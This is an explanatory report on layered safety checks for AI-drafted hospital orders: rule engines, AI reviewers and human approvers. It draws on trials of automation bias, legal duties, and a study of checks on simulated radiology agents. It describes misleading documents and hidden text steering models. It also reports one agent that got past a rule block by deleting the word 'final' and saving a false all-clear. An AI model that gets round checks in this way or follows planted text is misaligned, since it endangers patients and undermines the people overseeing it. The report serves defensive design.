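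Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The group given correct recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points overall and 18 for the top diagnosis alone. Only half of the cases in the flawed group contained errors. If the whole 14-point loss came from those cases, it would be about 28 points on each of them.

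The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it only compares wrong advice with right advice. Part of the 14-point difference may reflect the benefit of right advice rather than harm from the errors, so it doesn't show that these physicians would have done better without the model. The trial's comparison is still the relevant one for a hospital that already uses a drafting model, because its approvers will always have a draft in front of them.

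A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, comes closer to the approver's job. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error, and only one physician dealt with all four.

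In the survey, 90% of the same physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. An approver's impression of the drafts is therefore poor evidence that the approvals are working.

Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts are too few to give a precise miss rate. The simulation also didn't include physicians writing replies from scratch, who would have made some errors of their own. As a rough illustration, in the invented hospital whose AI reviewer passes 20 unsafe drafts out of 10,000, an approver who missed two thirds of them would stop about seven and release 13. More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty. Staying alert would be harder on a ward where only one in 500 of the drafts that reach the approver is unsafe.

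All the recent trials use written cases, which puts the approver at an unfair disadvantage because the physicians know nothing about the patient beyond the text that the model also has. The little evidence from real care is not encouraging. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians could question and examine their patients, but more than half of the harmful recommendations still ended up in the final documentation.

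Approvers can also reject good advice. Medical Economics describes "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. It is reportedly strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. If a hospital responds to the automation bias trials by telling its doctors to distrust every draft, they could block more drafts unnecessarily, and some patients would wait longer for an anticoagulant they need.

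### Who answers first

An approver can see the draft straight away or form an opinion before seeing it. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) calls these the concurrent and the sequential workflow. A queue of drafted orders is concurrent by design, since the order is already there when the clinician opens the case.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a collaborator. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. In one group, the model gave its diagnoses and next steps first. In the other, the physicians answered first with conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could revise their answers after reading the model's analysis. In both groups, the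 system could compare the physician's answers with the model's, showing where they agreed and criticising each diagnosis.

Physicians scored 85% when they saw the model's output before answering and 82% when they saw it after giving an initial answer. The second group's initial answers scored 75%. The 3-point difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the model's output first.

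The trial doesn't establish that approvers should see the draft first. The model scored 87% by itself, so a physician who relied on it would usually gain. Because nobody had planted errors in its answers, the trial can't show which order protects better when the model is wrong. The group that answered first provides a hint. After reading the model's analysis, these physicians improved their scores for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12, so answering first didn't always stop them from giving up a better answer.

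The trial also compared the model's diagnoses with the physician's in a sample of 58 cases. The model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model answered first and in 48% when it answered second, despite instructions to disregard the physician's input. A physician will feel more certain when a second opinion matches the first, but in many of these cases the model may have repeated what it had read.

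Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect on a larger scale by running 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 8 models in 21 configurations, some with more computation for reasoning than others. Each configuration analysed a case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, and then with misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis and recommended plausible but wrong next steps.

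With the expert's input, the correct diagnosis appeared in the model's list more often in every configuration, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain is copying, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. The misleading input lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without extra reasoning, and between 1.7 and 4.4 for GPT-5 with more reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. All of these models now have successors.

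Models also repeated wrong next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting 11.1%. Telling the model explicitly that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input in the three models where Lopez and colleagues tried it.

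These simulations involved no clinicians, but they matter for the design of approval screens. Suppose the admitting doctor types "bleeding risk low" into the notes without having read last month's letter. The model may then write a draft that plays down the ulcer, and the doctor may take the draft as confirmation. If the hospital wants an independent opinion from the model, the software should withhold the clinician's opinion, since telling the model to ignore it evidently isn't enough. Withholding it completely is difficult because clinical notes mix observations with opinions, often in the same sentence.

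### Ten hours of approvals

Suppose one clinician has to approve 200 drafts in a shift and spends three minutes on each:

200 × 3 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours

A clinician who had to approve 200 drafts in an eight-hour shift would have 2.4 minutes for each if they did nothing else. If approvals could take up only a quarter of the shift, they would have 36 seconds.

Three minutes is not much time for a review. The junior pharmacists in the prescription review study by Liu, Ding and colleagues averaged 2.33 minutes per prescription without AI help, which comes to almost eight hours for 200. The physicians in the study by Everett and colleagues took over ten minutes per case (631 seconds when the model went first and 688 when it went second). At that pace, 200 cases would take at least 35 hours. Those cases were diagnostic puzzles, and most orders are simpler, but the enoxaparin decision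 is closer to a puzzle than to a repeat prescription.

AI drafts don't necessarily save enough time elsewhere to offset the time spent checking them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of 10,679 replies to patients' messages in which physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading, wrote longer replies and took no less time to reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, which found that physicians may spend more time editing AI-generated responses than they would writing their own.

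If a hospital plans for 200 approvals per shift, most of them will therefore be cursory, even if every approver is conscientious. But more time alone wouldn't solve the problem. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, four times the allowance in this example, and the wrong recommendations still lowered their scores.

### The BMJ critique and the replies to it

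In *Clinician in the loop*, an analysis for *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) conclude that clinician oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the choice not to biopsy, and the doctor is liable for the delay if the tool was right.

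According to the critique, this form of oversight assumes that clinicians who already have little time or attention to spare can both care for patients and reliably catch a complex system's errors. The miss rates in the simulation and the time budget are good reasons to doubt that they can.

The argument is most convincing against a system in which the clinician is the only safeguard. In a layered system, the approver doesn't have to recalculate the kidney function, because a rule has already done so. The argument is still a fair objection to any hospital that answers every question about its AI with "a doctor signs off on it". Critics and defenders of human approval have proposed several ways to improve it, some better supported by evidence than others.

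**Judging before seeing the draft.** Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, want clinicians to record their own judgement in every case before the software reveals the model's. The aim is mainly to keep the clinician's errors independent of the model's, and the paper proposes an audit to measure that independence. Everett and colleagues tested this order for overall accuracy, with good results, but did not test it against planted errors. Amoei and colleagues also cite a trial in medical students in which "cognitive forcing", a set of techniques for making people question their first impression, failed to reduce diagnostic errors. Writing down a judgement first is simpler, but it takes time, so it would be reasonable for an anticoagulant in a patient with an ulcer but excessive for a repeat prescription of eye drops.

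**Directing attention** is the idea with the most direct support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues followed up their first trial with *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026. They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of the recommendation for each case, averaged from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

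In effect, the second cue was an AI reviewer that reported to a human approver. The result suggests that an approver can work better with an AI reviewer than alone, but the physicians received both cues at once, so the trial can't show which cue helped. One weakness of a traffic light is that an approver who learns to trust it may stop reading the drafts it marks green.

A more specific cue would point the approver to whatever the software could not verify. For the enoxaparin order, the screen could show that the dose fits the patient's kidney function, that a letter mentions a bleeding ulcer, and that nothing in the record shows whether the ulcer has healed. The approver can ask her or look for a recent endoscopy. This seems a better use of a clinician's three minutes than rechecking the arithmetic. Neither of Qazi's trials tested this kind of cue, because their cues rated the recommendation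 as a whole.

**Workload limits.** If each approval takes three minutes and a clinician has two hours for them, the software should assign no more than 40. A survey of 6,695 physicians, cited by Amoei and colleagues, provides indirect evidence for a limit, since burnout and fatigue were associated with more self-reported major errors. None of these trials varied the number of drafts per physician, so they don't show whether 40 is a better limit than 60.

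**Planted test cases.** The researchers measured how many errors physicians miss by putting errors into drafts. A hospital could do the same during routine work if its software prevents planted orders from reaching patients. With two planted drafts a day among 200, an approver would see 40 in 20 shifts. If the approver missed a third of them, the estimated miss rate would be accurate to within about 15 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a careful approver from one who clicks through everything. The trials show that this method can measure misses, but not that routine testing makes approvers more vigilant. Clinicians may also resent it, particularly if managers use the results for discipline rather than to reduce the workload.

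*The case for delegated AI autonomy* argues instead for letting AI handle some cases without a clinician. That would give clinicians more time for difficult drafts. It would also move those cases from A2 to A3, where the hospital can no longer name an approver and needs good evidence about the other layers.

### What the law asks

Toro-Tobon writes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. The legal requirements are less specific.

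The EU's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the providers who build them and those who use them. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also specifically requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, though the trials in Pakistan suggest that awareness is a weak defence against it.

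Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The organisation has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also has to monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. This comes close to the requirements for a named approver, but neither article requires a clinician to approve every output or sets a minimum time for doing so.

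These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Software that recommends doses would usually belong to the second group.

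The screen for the enoxaparin draft would have to show at least the weight, the creatinine, the calculated clearance and the source of the dose to meet the independent review condition in the FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support software. The guidance doesn't create a duty to approve anything, and the condition doesn't require a hospital to name an approver, give that person time or keep a record of what they saw.

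A hospital can therefore meet the US condition with software that displays its reasons to someone who has 36 seconds to read them. That arrangement would be harder to defend in the EU once Article 26 applies, because the article requires "necessary support" for the approver, who would have ten hours of approvals to complete in an eight-hour shift.

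## How the checks are connected

The connections between the checks determine what happens to a draft that fails and whether the pharmacy receives the order that the clinician approved. Even with good rules, a good AI reviewer and a careful clinician, a hospital can still give a patient the wrong dose if, for example, someone changes the order after the clinician signs it.

### The path of a draft

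For the 78-year-old's enoxaparin, a sensible path has five steps.

| Step | What happens there | If the draft fails | Who may overturn the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and format | Software compares patient identifiers and looks for empty or impossible fields | The draft stops | Nobody; someone has to correct the data |
| Rule engine | Fixed rules compare structured facts with limits | The draft goes back to the model with the rule it broke | A senior clinician, for rules that allow it |
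| AI reviewer | A second model compares the draft with the whole record | The draft goes back to the model or on to the approver | The approver, with a written reason |
| Named approver | A clinician accepts or refuses | The order ends | Nobody; a clinician can write a new order |
| Execution | Software confirms that nothing relevant has changed since the approval | The approval lapses | Nobody; the order needs a new approval |

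The identity check comes first because the later checks are of little use if the draft belongs to another patient. The rules come before the AI reviewer because they take a fraction of a second, while a language model costs money and can be slow. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rejected one candidate for their AI checker partly because it took about 25 minutes per simulated task. The approver comes last because clinicians have the least time to spare and can use the earlier verdicts to decide where to look.

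If a draft has to pass every check and nobody revises it, the order of the automatic checks affects only the delay and the cost of running them, since the same drafts pass in any order. Revision changes this, because a new draft that satisfies one check can fail another. For example, if the AI reviewer rejects enoxaparin and the model switches to a different anticoagulant, the new drug has its own limits for patients with reduced kidney function. The revised draft therefore has to start again at the first step.

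The arrangement also depends on the model having no other way to change the record. Eminovic and colleagues placed their checks directly before every action that writes or sends something, and did not check actions that only read.

### What a verdict triggers

Sending a draft back to the model works well when the model has misread a number. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes a checker that tests an answer for four problems: values that are not in the record, contradictions of the record, dangerous recommendations and failure to address the question. If the answer fails, the software discards it and the model writes another, up to three times.

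Redrafting can't fix some problems. If the record mentions a bleeding ulcer, rewording the recommendation won't settle whether the patient should have an anticoagulant, so the software should send the case straight to the approver. Kumar and Jha's specification sends a recommendation blocked by a contraindication to an escalation queue. Such a queue needs an owner and a deadline, or blocked cases will be delayed without anyone noticing.

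*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper about self-improving agents, sets the rule that a language model's approval can never override a rejection by a fixed software check. The model still serves as an adviser because fixed checks can't assess meaning. In the example system, this rule prevents an AI reviewer from releasing a dose that a fixed check has rejected, even if the reviewer approves it because of hidden text in a letter saying that a pharmacist agreed.

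The rule doesn't cover when people may override a check. An approver has to be able to override the AI reviewer, since many of its blocks will be wrong. A dosing limit should be harder to override, and a block for a mismatched patient identifier should be impossible to override.

### Why an edit cancels the approval

If the approver accepts enoxaparin 50 mg once a day and a colleague then changes the interval to 12 hours to fit the ward's drug rounds, the approval on file no longer matches the order. Software can't reliably distinguish harmless edits from dangerous ones, so any change to the patient, drug, dose, route or timing should cancel the approval.

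US law already requires this for controlled substances such as strong opioids. Under eCFR's *Electronic prescription application requirements*, the software must show the prescriber the patient's name, the drug, the strength, the quantity and the directions. The prescriber marks the prescription as ready and then signs it with two-factor authentication. A change between these two steps requires another review, and a change after signing cancels the prescription. A prescriber may sign several prescriptions for one patient at once, but only after marking each one as ready while its details are on the screen. Enoxaparin isn't a controlled substance, so a hospital would have to adopt these requirements for it voluntarily.

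The software should also rerun the rule engine and the AI reviewer after the approver edits an order and before the order is released. If the approver raises the dose to 60 mg while signing, neither has checked the new dose.

An approval can also go out of date without any edit. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes software that ties each approval to one execution and to the circumstances in which someone gave it. In its example, a company approves an invoice payment and then blocks the vendor, which makes the old approval invalid. Similarly, a blood count that arrives after someone approves the enoxaparin order might show that the patient is bleeding. But if every new result cancelled every approval, orders on a busy ward would keep lapsing. The hospital therefore has to decide which facts each kind of approval depends on. For an anticoagulant, these would include weight, kidney function,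 blood count and any new bleeding.

The same software marks the approval as used when execution begins, so a crash can't lead to a second execution and a duplicate dose of anticoagulant. However, if the crash happens before the pharmacy receives the order, the patient gets no dose until someone notices.

### When a check is unavailable

Eminovic and colleagues' software blocks the action if the AI checker is unavailable, which is the usual safe default because a missing verdict shouldn't count as approval. They counted these failures against task success rather than safety, which makes sense for the documents they studied. For prescriptions, this method would leave out the harm caused by delay. For example, a patient with a clot in her lung may die if her treatment is blocked while the checker is unavailable.

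The default therefore has to depend on the task. A hospital might choose something like this:

| Task | AI reviewer is down | Rule engine is down |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat prescription of eye drops | Wait | Wait |
| Non-urgent change to a long-term medicine | Wait until a set time, then ask a pharmacist to review the record | Wait until a set time, then ask a pharmacist to check the dose |
| First dose of an anticoagulant for a new clot | The approver reads the letters and decides now | Two clinicians calculate the dose separately and the approver decides now |

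In the last row, the screen has to show "not reviewed" instead of a green mark, so the approver knows which work the software hasn't done. If the identity check is down, staff should switch to paper, because they can't trust the software to attach the order to the right patient. Once the system is back, someone has to run the missed checks on the orders that went out without them.

For the most urgent cases, it may be better not to involve a language model. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a system that sorts messages from patients who have left hospital. Fixed triggers send messages about chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis and suicidal thoughts directly to a clinician, and the model writes no reply. The paper claims that this protects patients however they phrase their message. That seems optimistic, because a fixed trigger can only cover descriptions that someone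 thought of in advance.

The system also needs to record when it uses the fallback. Under the rules in eCFR, software may print a controlled-substance prescription if electronic transmission fails. The printout must name the pharmacy that should have received the electronic version, give the date and time, and state that transmission failed. A pharmacist can then check whether both versions arrived. Without a similar note on the enoxaparin order, the ward might give the first dose twice.

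### The danger of repeated revision

If a checker misses an unsafe draft 10% of the time, giving the model several tries makes a miss more likely. Suppose the model produces three unsafe drafts in a row and the checker's errors are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is:

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

With ten tries, it would be 65%.

Real drafts aren't independent. A checker that flagged one version will often flag a similar one, which lowers the figure, and a revision may fix the error. But the feedback can also make things worse, because it shows the model which words triggered the flag, and the model may remove those words and leave the error.

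Checking the same draft three times and taking a majority vote has the opposite effect, lowering the miss rate to 2.8% if the errors are independent, as it did for the panel of three reviewers. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeating a check from submitting new answers to it. It also warns that repeated agreement doesn't establish that a learned judge is sound, and a language model may well make the same mistake three times.

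A draft that passes only after many tries also deserves more suspicion than one that passes immediately. Suppose the checker passes 95% of safe drafts and 10% of unsafe ones. If half of a model's drafts for a certain kind of case are safe, about 10% of those that pass are unsafe. For a harder kind of case, where only 5% of the drafts are safe, two thirds of those that pass are unsafe. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematics problems. When human experts rechecked answers that had passed, the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts the model had needed.

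The clearest medical evidence comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six small open-weight models answered questions about images, checked their own answers and used the verdicts to revise them over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had passed the check, while only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected. This is a worst case in one respect, because each model checked its own work. Results improved when the check was a narrow question about a visible difference between two possible answers, and the model wasn't shown which one it had proposed.

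More rounds of review don't reliably help either. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a non-medical study, a second round raised the number of real errors found per document from 2.64 to 3.03, but it also raised false findings from 5.23 to 8.47. Once a reviewer has found the obvious errors, asking for more tends to produce speculation.

The software needs a limit on revisions, and a person has to take over when the model reaches it. That person should see how many times the draft failed and why. If the screen shows only the final version with two green marks, a draft that passed after repeated failures looks the same as one that passed at once.

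### The Charité study

An October 2026 preprint by Eminovic and colleagues is the most direct test so far of fixed rules and an AI checker used in sequence. The team, based mainly at the Charité hospital in Berlin, simulated a radiology department in which AI agents (language models that can use software tools) had to do one of three jobs: record whether someone had communicated a finding, prepare the radiology part of a cancer case conference, or update the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

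Three radiologists reviewed 48 invented scenarios and agreed on the correct handling of each. For 43 of them, the team also made a version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Six agents worked through all 91 versions under three sets of checks, which gives 1,638 episodes:

- With "permissions only", standard software checks covered matters such as access rights, valid formats and patient identity.
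- The second set added 11 fixed rules. They checked, for example, whether a cited document existed, was current and belonged to the right examination.
- The third set added an AI checker, Gemma-4-31B, which compared what the agent wanted to write with all the documents.

The agents ranged from Gemma itself to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. An agent could revise a blocked action twice. A program without a language model then compared the recorded statements with the radiologists' reference. The main outcome was the share of episodes with at least one high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect the patient's care.

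| Checks | High-severity errors, all episodes (95% confidence interval) | Without misleading document | With misleading document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7–26.2%) | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| Rules | 16.7% (11.0–22.3%) | 11.5% | 21.6% |
| Rules and AI checker | 13.2% (8.0–18.4%) | 8.3% | 17.4% |

Together, the two layers prevented about a third of the errors, a reduction of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The rules alone accounted for 2.8 points, but their separate benefit is uncertain because the interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5. Adding the AI checker to the rules accounted for 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). These averages across agents were exploratory. In the planned analysis of each agent separately, no overall difference in high-severity errors was clearly distinguishable from chance.

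The choice of agent mattered more than the checks. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. Even with both layers, GLM-5.3 made one in 14.6% of episodes.

The agents opened the misleading documents in 83% of the relevant episodes, whether or not an error followed. Of the seriously wrong statements they wrote, 58% cited the misleading document. The rules could confirm that a document existed and was current, but not that its contents were true.

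About two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. With both layers active, only 191 of 595 blocks (32%) prevented an error. With rules alone, 71 of 196 (36%) did, and half of the unnecessary blocks came from a single rule that rejected any status for which nobody had written a check.

Unnecessary blocks can do harm if the model then changes a correct draft. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a non-medical study, a second attempt corrected 12.3% of flagged wrong answers but spoiled 74.6% of flagged correct ones. At those rates, about 86% of flags would have to be right for second attempts to do more good than harm. The Charité agents evidently did much less damage, since they completed 60.1% of tasks correctly with permissions only and 64.9% with both layers. But in one episode, the checks wrongly blocked an agent's summary four times and the agent finished without saving it, though the episode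 still counts as free of high-severity errors.

A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes (24%) that had at least one justified block. In one case, an agent tried to record that a pulmonary embolism was definitely absent and called this the final report. It relied on an outside scan from two days earlier, while the hospital's own report was still a draft. A rule blocked the entry because no final report existed. The agent then removed the word "final" and saved the rest, including the false all-clear.

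The team also replaced the AI checker with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the agents. Errors rose by 2.1 points, but the interval ran from a 4.3-point reduction to an 8.4-point increase. The larger model blocked about half as many actions, and a similar share of its blocks were justified. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors come from false content that looks well supported, rather than from a weak checker. This is plausible, but one run with two agents can't rule out a modest benefit from the larger model.

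The study did not test a human layer, so 13.2% is the error rate before human approval. It is also not an estimate for ordinary hospitals, because the cases were synthetic and many were deliberately misleading. The agents wrote documentation rather than prescriptions. Still, the study scored medical content, so its results are more informative about patient harm than the Duke gates' near-zero rates of rule violations.

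More than half of the errors (55%) arose when an agent reported a task as complete, often without sending a question that it should have asked. Eminovic and colleagues recommend that people confirm a task before it closes and concentrate on statements that the software can't verify.

### Choosing cases for closer review

An approver who can't study every draft needs a way to choose which ones to study. The model's own confidence is a poor guide. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, instead tried assessing whether the record contains enough evidence to make a diagnosis.

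One system uses a small model that runs inside the hospital. The model takes a history from a simulated patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The software then hides the diagnosis and the reasoning, and asks the same model to rate the evidence alone on five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The software reads the probability the model assigns to each level rather than just the level it chooses, corrects for the model's bias toward particular levels when given no evidence, and averages the result into a score between 0 and 1. The system automatically accepts the half of the cases with the highest scores, and clinicians review the other half.

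The model diagnosed 84.0% of 551 cases of seven common acute conditions correctly. In the half of cases where its diagnosis was accepted rather than sent to clinicians, it was correct 98.9% of the time. Only three of its 88 wrong diagnoses were in that half. The model was wrong in about three in ten of the cases that went to clinicians, so reviewers would have found errors often enough to stay alert.

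The results were worse elsewhere, so the hospital tests the procedure on 120 to 300 local cases before going live. The procedure may accept cases automatically only if the lower confidence limit for the proportion of correct diagnoses in the accepted half is at least 95%. If the score fails this test, the software repeats each consultation five times and checks for a consensus. If that also fails, clinicians review every case.

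Abdominal pain cases usually needed the five repeat consultations. Cases from many specialties failed altogether. Only 55% of the accepted half were correct, and a larger cloud model raised this to just 86%. In a set of liver cancer cases, the accepted half was 98.9% correct with full records but 84.6% correct without the imaging reports. Repeating the consultation didn't help there because the model kept making the same mistake.

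A high score means that the evidence seems sufficient, but the model may still misinterpret it. In one run, the case of a patient with an inflamed gallbladder scored 0.853 and was in the accepted half, but the diagnosis was wrong. The model diagnosed the same patient correctly in the other four runs. A false letter could also raise the score by appearing to supply missing evidence.

The study was retrospective and didn't measure clinicians' time or performance. It also dealt with diagnoses, so nobody knows how well such a score would work for prescriptions. Automatic acceptance would also mean delegating decisions instead of approving them.

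A hospital that keeps its approvers could use the score to divide their time instead. Spending four minutes on each of the 100 lowest-scoring drafts and 30 seconds on each of the other 100 would cut the time for 200 approvals from ten hours to 7.5. A random sample of the high-scoring drafts should also get the full four minutes, so that the hospital can learn which errors the score misses. Qiu and colleagues also recommend hiding the model's diagnosis from the reviewing clinician at first, because the model is most often wrong in the cases that clinicians review.

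### One patient, three versions

In the first version, the 78-year-old has no ulcer and no other reason to avoid an anticoagulant. The draft for 50 mg every 12 hours passes the identity check, but the rule engine blocks it because her kidney function is too poor for that dose. The model changes the interval to once a day, without a clinician having to do the arithmetic, and the new draft goes back to the first check. This time it passes the rules, the AI reviewer finds nothing in the letters to object to, and the approver signs.

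In the second version, she had a brain haemorrhage three weeks ago. This is recorded in a letter from another hospital but not in any structured field, so the once-daily draft passes every rule. The AI reviewer finds the sentence in the letter, quotes it and sends the case to the approver, who has to weigh the risk of a second haemorrhage against the risk of leaving the clot untreated and will probably call a specialist. If the software had returned the draft to the model instead, the model might have added "monitor for bleeding" and the draft might have passed on the next try. If the AI reviewer had been down and the software had treated the missing review as a pass, the approver might never have opened the letter.

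In the third version, she has had the same haemorrhage, but the other hospital's letter states that a head scan showed no bleeding. The doctor who wrote it had copied the result of an older scan. The rule engine has nothing to compare, and the AI reviewer finds that the draft and the letter agree, so both let the order through.

Only the approver can still stop the order, by asking for the scan report and noticing the date, or by phoning the other hospital. An approver with 36 seconds for the order is unlikely to phone. The screen can help by showing that the all-clear comes from an outside letter and that the report isn't in the record. A rule could require the report before anyone starts an anticoagulant in such a patient, but this patient would then have to wait for it with a clot in her lung.

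## Whether the checks fail on the same cases

In the third version of the example, one false sentence in a letter got the enoxaparin order past both the rule engine and the AI reviewer. The value of a second check depends on how often both checks miss the same faulty draft. The usual estimate multiplies their miss rates, which is correct only if the reviewer does equally well on the faulty drafts that the rules miss and those that they catch.

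### The joint miss rate

For two layers with miss rates p1 and p2, the share of unsafe drafts that both miss is:

Joint miss rate = p1 × p2 + φ × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))

The product p1 × p2 is the usual estimate, and the rest of the formula corrects it for overlap in the two layers' misses. φ (phi) is the correlation between those misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated, positive if the layers tend to miss the same drafts, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

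Suppose two layers each miss 10% of the 200 unsafe drafts in the invented hospital:

| φ | Joint miss rate | Drafts that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | about 4 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | about 9 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 20 |

A correlation of 0.1 would count as weak in most fields, yet here it nearly doubles the joint misses.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies the same formula to software that protects chatbots from manipulation. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that φ can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. If a reviewer misses 10% of unsafe drafts and a rule engine misses 53%, φ can't exceed 0.31. At that value, the rule engine misses every unsafe draft that the reviewer misses, so it adds no protection. A φ of 0.3 can therefore mean moderate overlap in one pair of layers and complete overlap in another.

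The other limit is that both layers have to judge the same input. If the model rewrites a draft after the rule engine blocks it, the AI reviewer sees a different draft. The hospital then has to count the unsafe drafts that remain after both checks.

With three layers, each miss rate has to be conditional on what the earlier layers let through:

Joint miss rate = P(rules miss) × P(reviewer misses, if the rules missed) × P(approver misses, if both missed)

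Suppose the rules miss 100 of the 200 unsafe drafts. The reviewer misses 10% of all unsafe drafts, but misses 15 of the 100 that passed the rules, because their problems are subtler. The approver misses half of all unsafe drafts, but misses 12 of the 15 that passed both earlier checks. All three checks therefore miss 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 6% of the unsafe drafts, or 12 drafts. Multiplying the overall miss rates would give 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5%, or 5 drafts.

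Knowing φ for every pair of layers isn't enough to work out how often all three miss the same unsafe draft. If each layer misses half of all unsafe drafts and no two layers' misses are correlated, the share that all three miss can be anywhere from zero to a quarter.

The approver's miss rate is the easiest to get wrong. In Biro's simulation, physicians failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts, but no other check had filtered those drafts first. The errors left after two checks are probably harder to see, and the automation bias trials suggest that seeing that both checks passed a draft could make an approver less careful. An approver who has met the patient might catch some of these errors more often than expected, because they know things the software didn't. A hospital that plants test drafts should therefore run them through the rule engine and the AI reviewer first, and show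 approvers only the ones that pass, with the verdicts attached.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and takes the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether independently developed programs also fail independently. According to Amoei and colleagues' summary, the experiment put each of 27 versions through one million tests, and the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

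*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) provides a framework that explains why separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, which is enough to cause shared failures even if the programmers don't copy from each other or share a textbook.

Let θ (theta) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Two independently written versions both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

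Average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the estimate we get by multiplying the failure rates. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the versions fail together more often than estimated.

The same applies to checks on drafts. Suppose a typical checker misses 2.5% of the easy unsafe drafts, which make up 80% of unsafe drafts, and 40% of the hard ones. Its overall miss rate is 10%. Two such checkers from different makers, with nothing in common except the drafts they check, would both miss 0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 3.25% of unsafe drafts, more than three times the 1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. Their φ is 0.25.

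Voting among versions has a related weakness. If 70% of versions get an input wrong, a majority vote of three will be wrong 78% of the time, which is worse than using a single version. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition that must hold for several versions to be better than one.

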